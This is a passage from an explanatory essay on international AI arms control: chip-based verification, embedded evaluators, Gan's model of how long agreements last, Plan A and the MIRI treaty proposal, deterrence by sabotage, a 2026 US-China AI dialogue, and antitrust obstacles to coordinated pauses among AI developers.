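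Inspectors have a better chance inside a known data centre. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are working on. The developer would then show inspectors a training record that accounts for the snapshots, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to check. If 1 per cent of the chips were working on a forbidden run, examining 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. The method assumes the snapshots are genuine and the data centre is on the inspectors' list. Nobody has used such a system between rival states, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement.

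Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are the furthest along. Anthropic has given six METR researchers this kind of access, along with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but the researchers may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. Other outside groups get less access, and some need permission to publish.

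Evaluators can notice things that a chip count would not reveal, such as researchers using a model during its waiting period, but they could still miss a project hidden from most of the company's staff. Written risk reports are easier to manipulate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a developer could write one document for the law and another for itself, and thinks Anthropic already did so when it wrote a separate framework to satisfy a California law. An American nonprofit working in an American company would also do little to reassure China. China would want its own inspectors or a neutral body, and either would raise Coe and Vaynman's problem again.

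### Equal limits or unequal ones?

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20. Under a common ceiling of 20, the United States would give up four-fifths of its compute and China would give up none. A freeze would preserve the American advantage. If both cut by half, the ratio would stay at five to one, but the gap would shrink from 80 units to 40. All three limits treat the two countries equally in some sense, so an appeal to equality won't determine which one to choose.

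Governments also disagree about what arms control is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes limits that reduce arms, limits that make a crisis less dangerous, and limits that give one side an advantage, and finds that policymakers have often pursued all three together. Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead in compute, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a longer American lead as leverage in negotiations. The Chinese government would have reason to see a freeze as a way to make that lead permanent.

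Negotiators could instead allow more AI development to the side that faces the greater threat, much as the Washington Naval Treaty took account of how many oceans each navy had to defend. But nobody can verify how threatened a country is, and each government would gain by exaggerating the threats it faced and understating how much a catastrophe would harm it.

In the main example of Gan's model, each country expects half of the strategic control if both race, and the agreement lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If the leader expects 45 per cent, it lasts until month 25.7. Treating the follower generously can therefore make an agreement last longer, but letting the follower have more chips has the opposite effect, because it could then catch up faster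 after a breakout.

The leader would do better to offer something that doesn't speed up a secret programme, such as safety research, paid use of its existing AI systems or a promise not to exploit its lead. Access to a system can help a follower copy it, and a promise not to exploit a lead is credible only if the leader would lose a lot by breaking it. These offers would still be safer than equalising the two sides' research compute before anyone could monitor it well.

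### A pause, a treaty or a threat of sabotage?

**Plan A**, from the AI Futures Project, is a scenario for a negotiated slowdown in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute and trains AI only in audited clusters, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

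A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison isn't exact, because Gan's countries stop at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Supporters can also reply that six years of transparency before the pause would make monitoring cheaper, and that negotiators could limit the growth of compute. The risk also depends on what happens after the pause. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower goes on to finish its own, the risk is 79 per cent.

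Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter **treaty**. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely. People could still use today's safe applications. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the training limit.

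A ceiling on compute would limit capabilities less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, after three years a run at the ceiling could match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make such progress. This restriction is much harder to verify than the compute limits, because a few people can develop an idea without a large data centre. It would also put some scientific work under international control, which many researchers would resist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

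In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead expect that rivals would sabotage a state nearing a decisive lead. This might begin with spying and cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every major power could do this, none could count on a bid for dominance succeeding. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

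The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the only evidence may be a new building and a rumour about a better method. An early strike could start a war over an ordinary data centre, while a late one would achieve nothing. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers with their knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

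Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can add that it doesn't need certainty, because a government might abandon a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars if it thought a rival would probably wreck it. Rivals may also consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine.

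Sabotage could support a treaty by giving the injured party more time. In Gan's example, a leader that needs two months to restart loses eight months of cooperation, but it could recover all eight by delaying a breakout by two months. But a government that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to conceal them, which makes inspection harder. A treaty that relied on both sabotage and inspection would have to persuade each side to reveal its most valuable data centres to the country most likely to attack them.

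### What have governments and companies agreed?

After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither limits AI development, but being able to explain an accident quickly could stop one side from mistaking it for an attack. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues more generally that governments must overcome political obstacles before the technical problem of proving compliance without helping spies becomes relevant.

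Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September that includes independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It sets no limit on AI development, though outside evaluators could eventually verify one.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Altman had already endorsed Pachocki's common limits.

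Companies that agreed on such limits among themselves might break competition law. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat a plain agreement to produce less as illegal without weighing its benefits. Safety is a poor defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts are more likely to allow a shared technical standard, because they usually weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. They could see a promise by every developer not to train beyond a certain capability as either a technical standard or an agreement to produce less.

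Companies can pursue a slowdown with less antitrust risk by each deciding on its own to slow down, or by jointly asking the government for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. They consider pauses that are voluntary, set by contract between developers, run by a shared auditor, or required by law. A legal requirement would best avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

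UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. The Democrats' victories in the November elections have improved the chances of a bill, but The Straits Times reports that Trump opposes broad restrictions. If he vetoed one, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress to override him.
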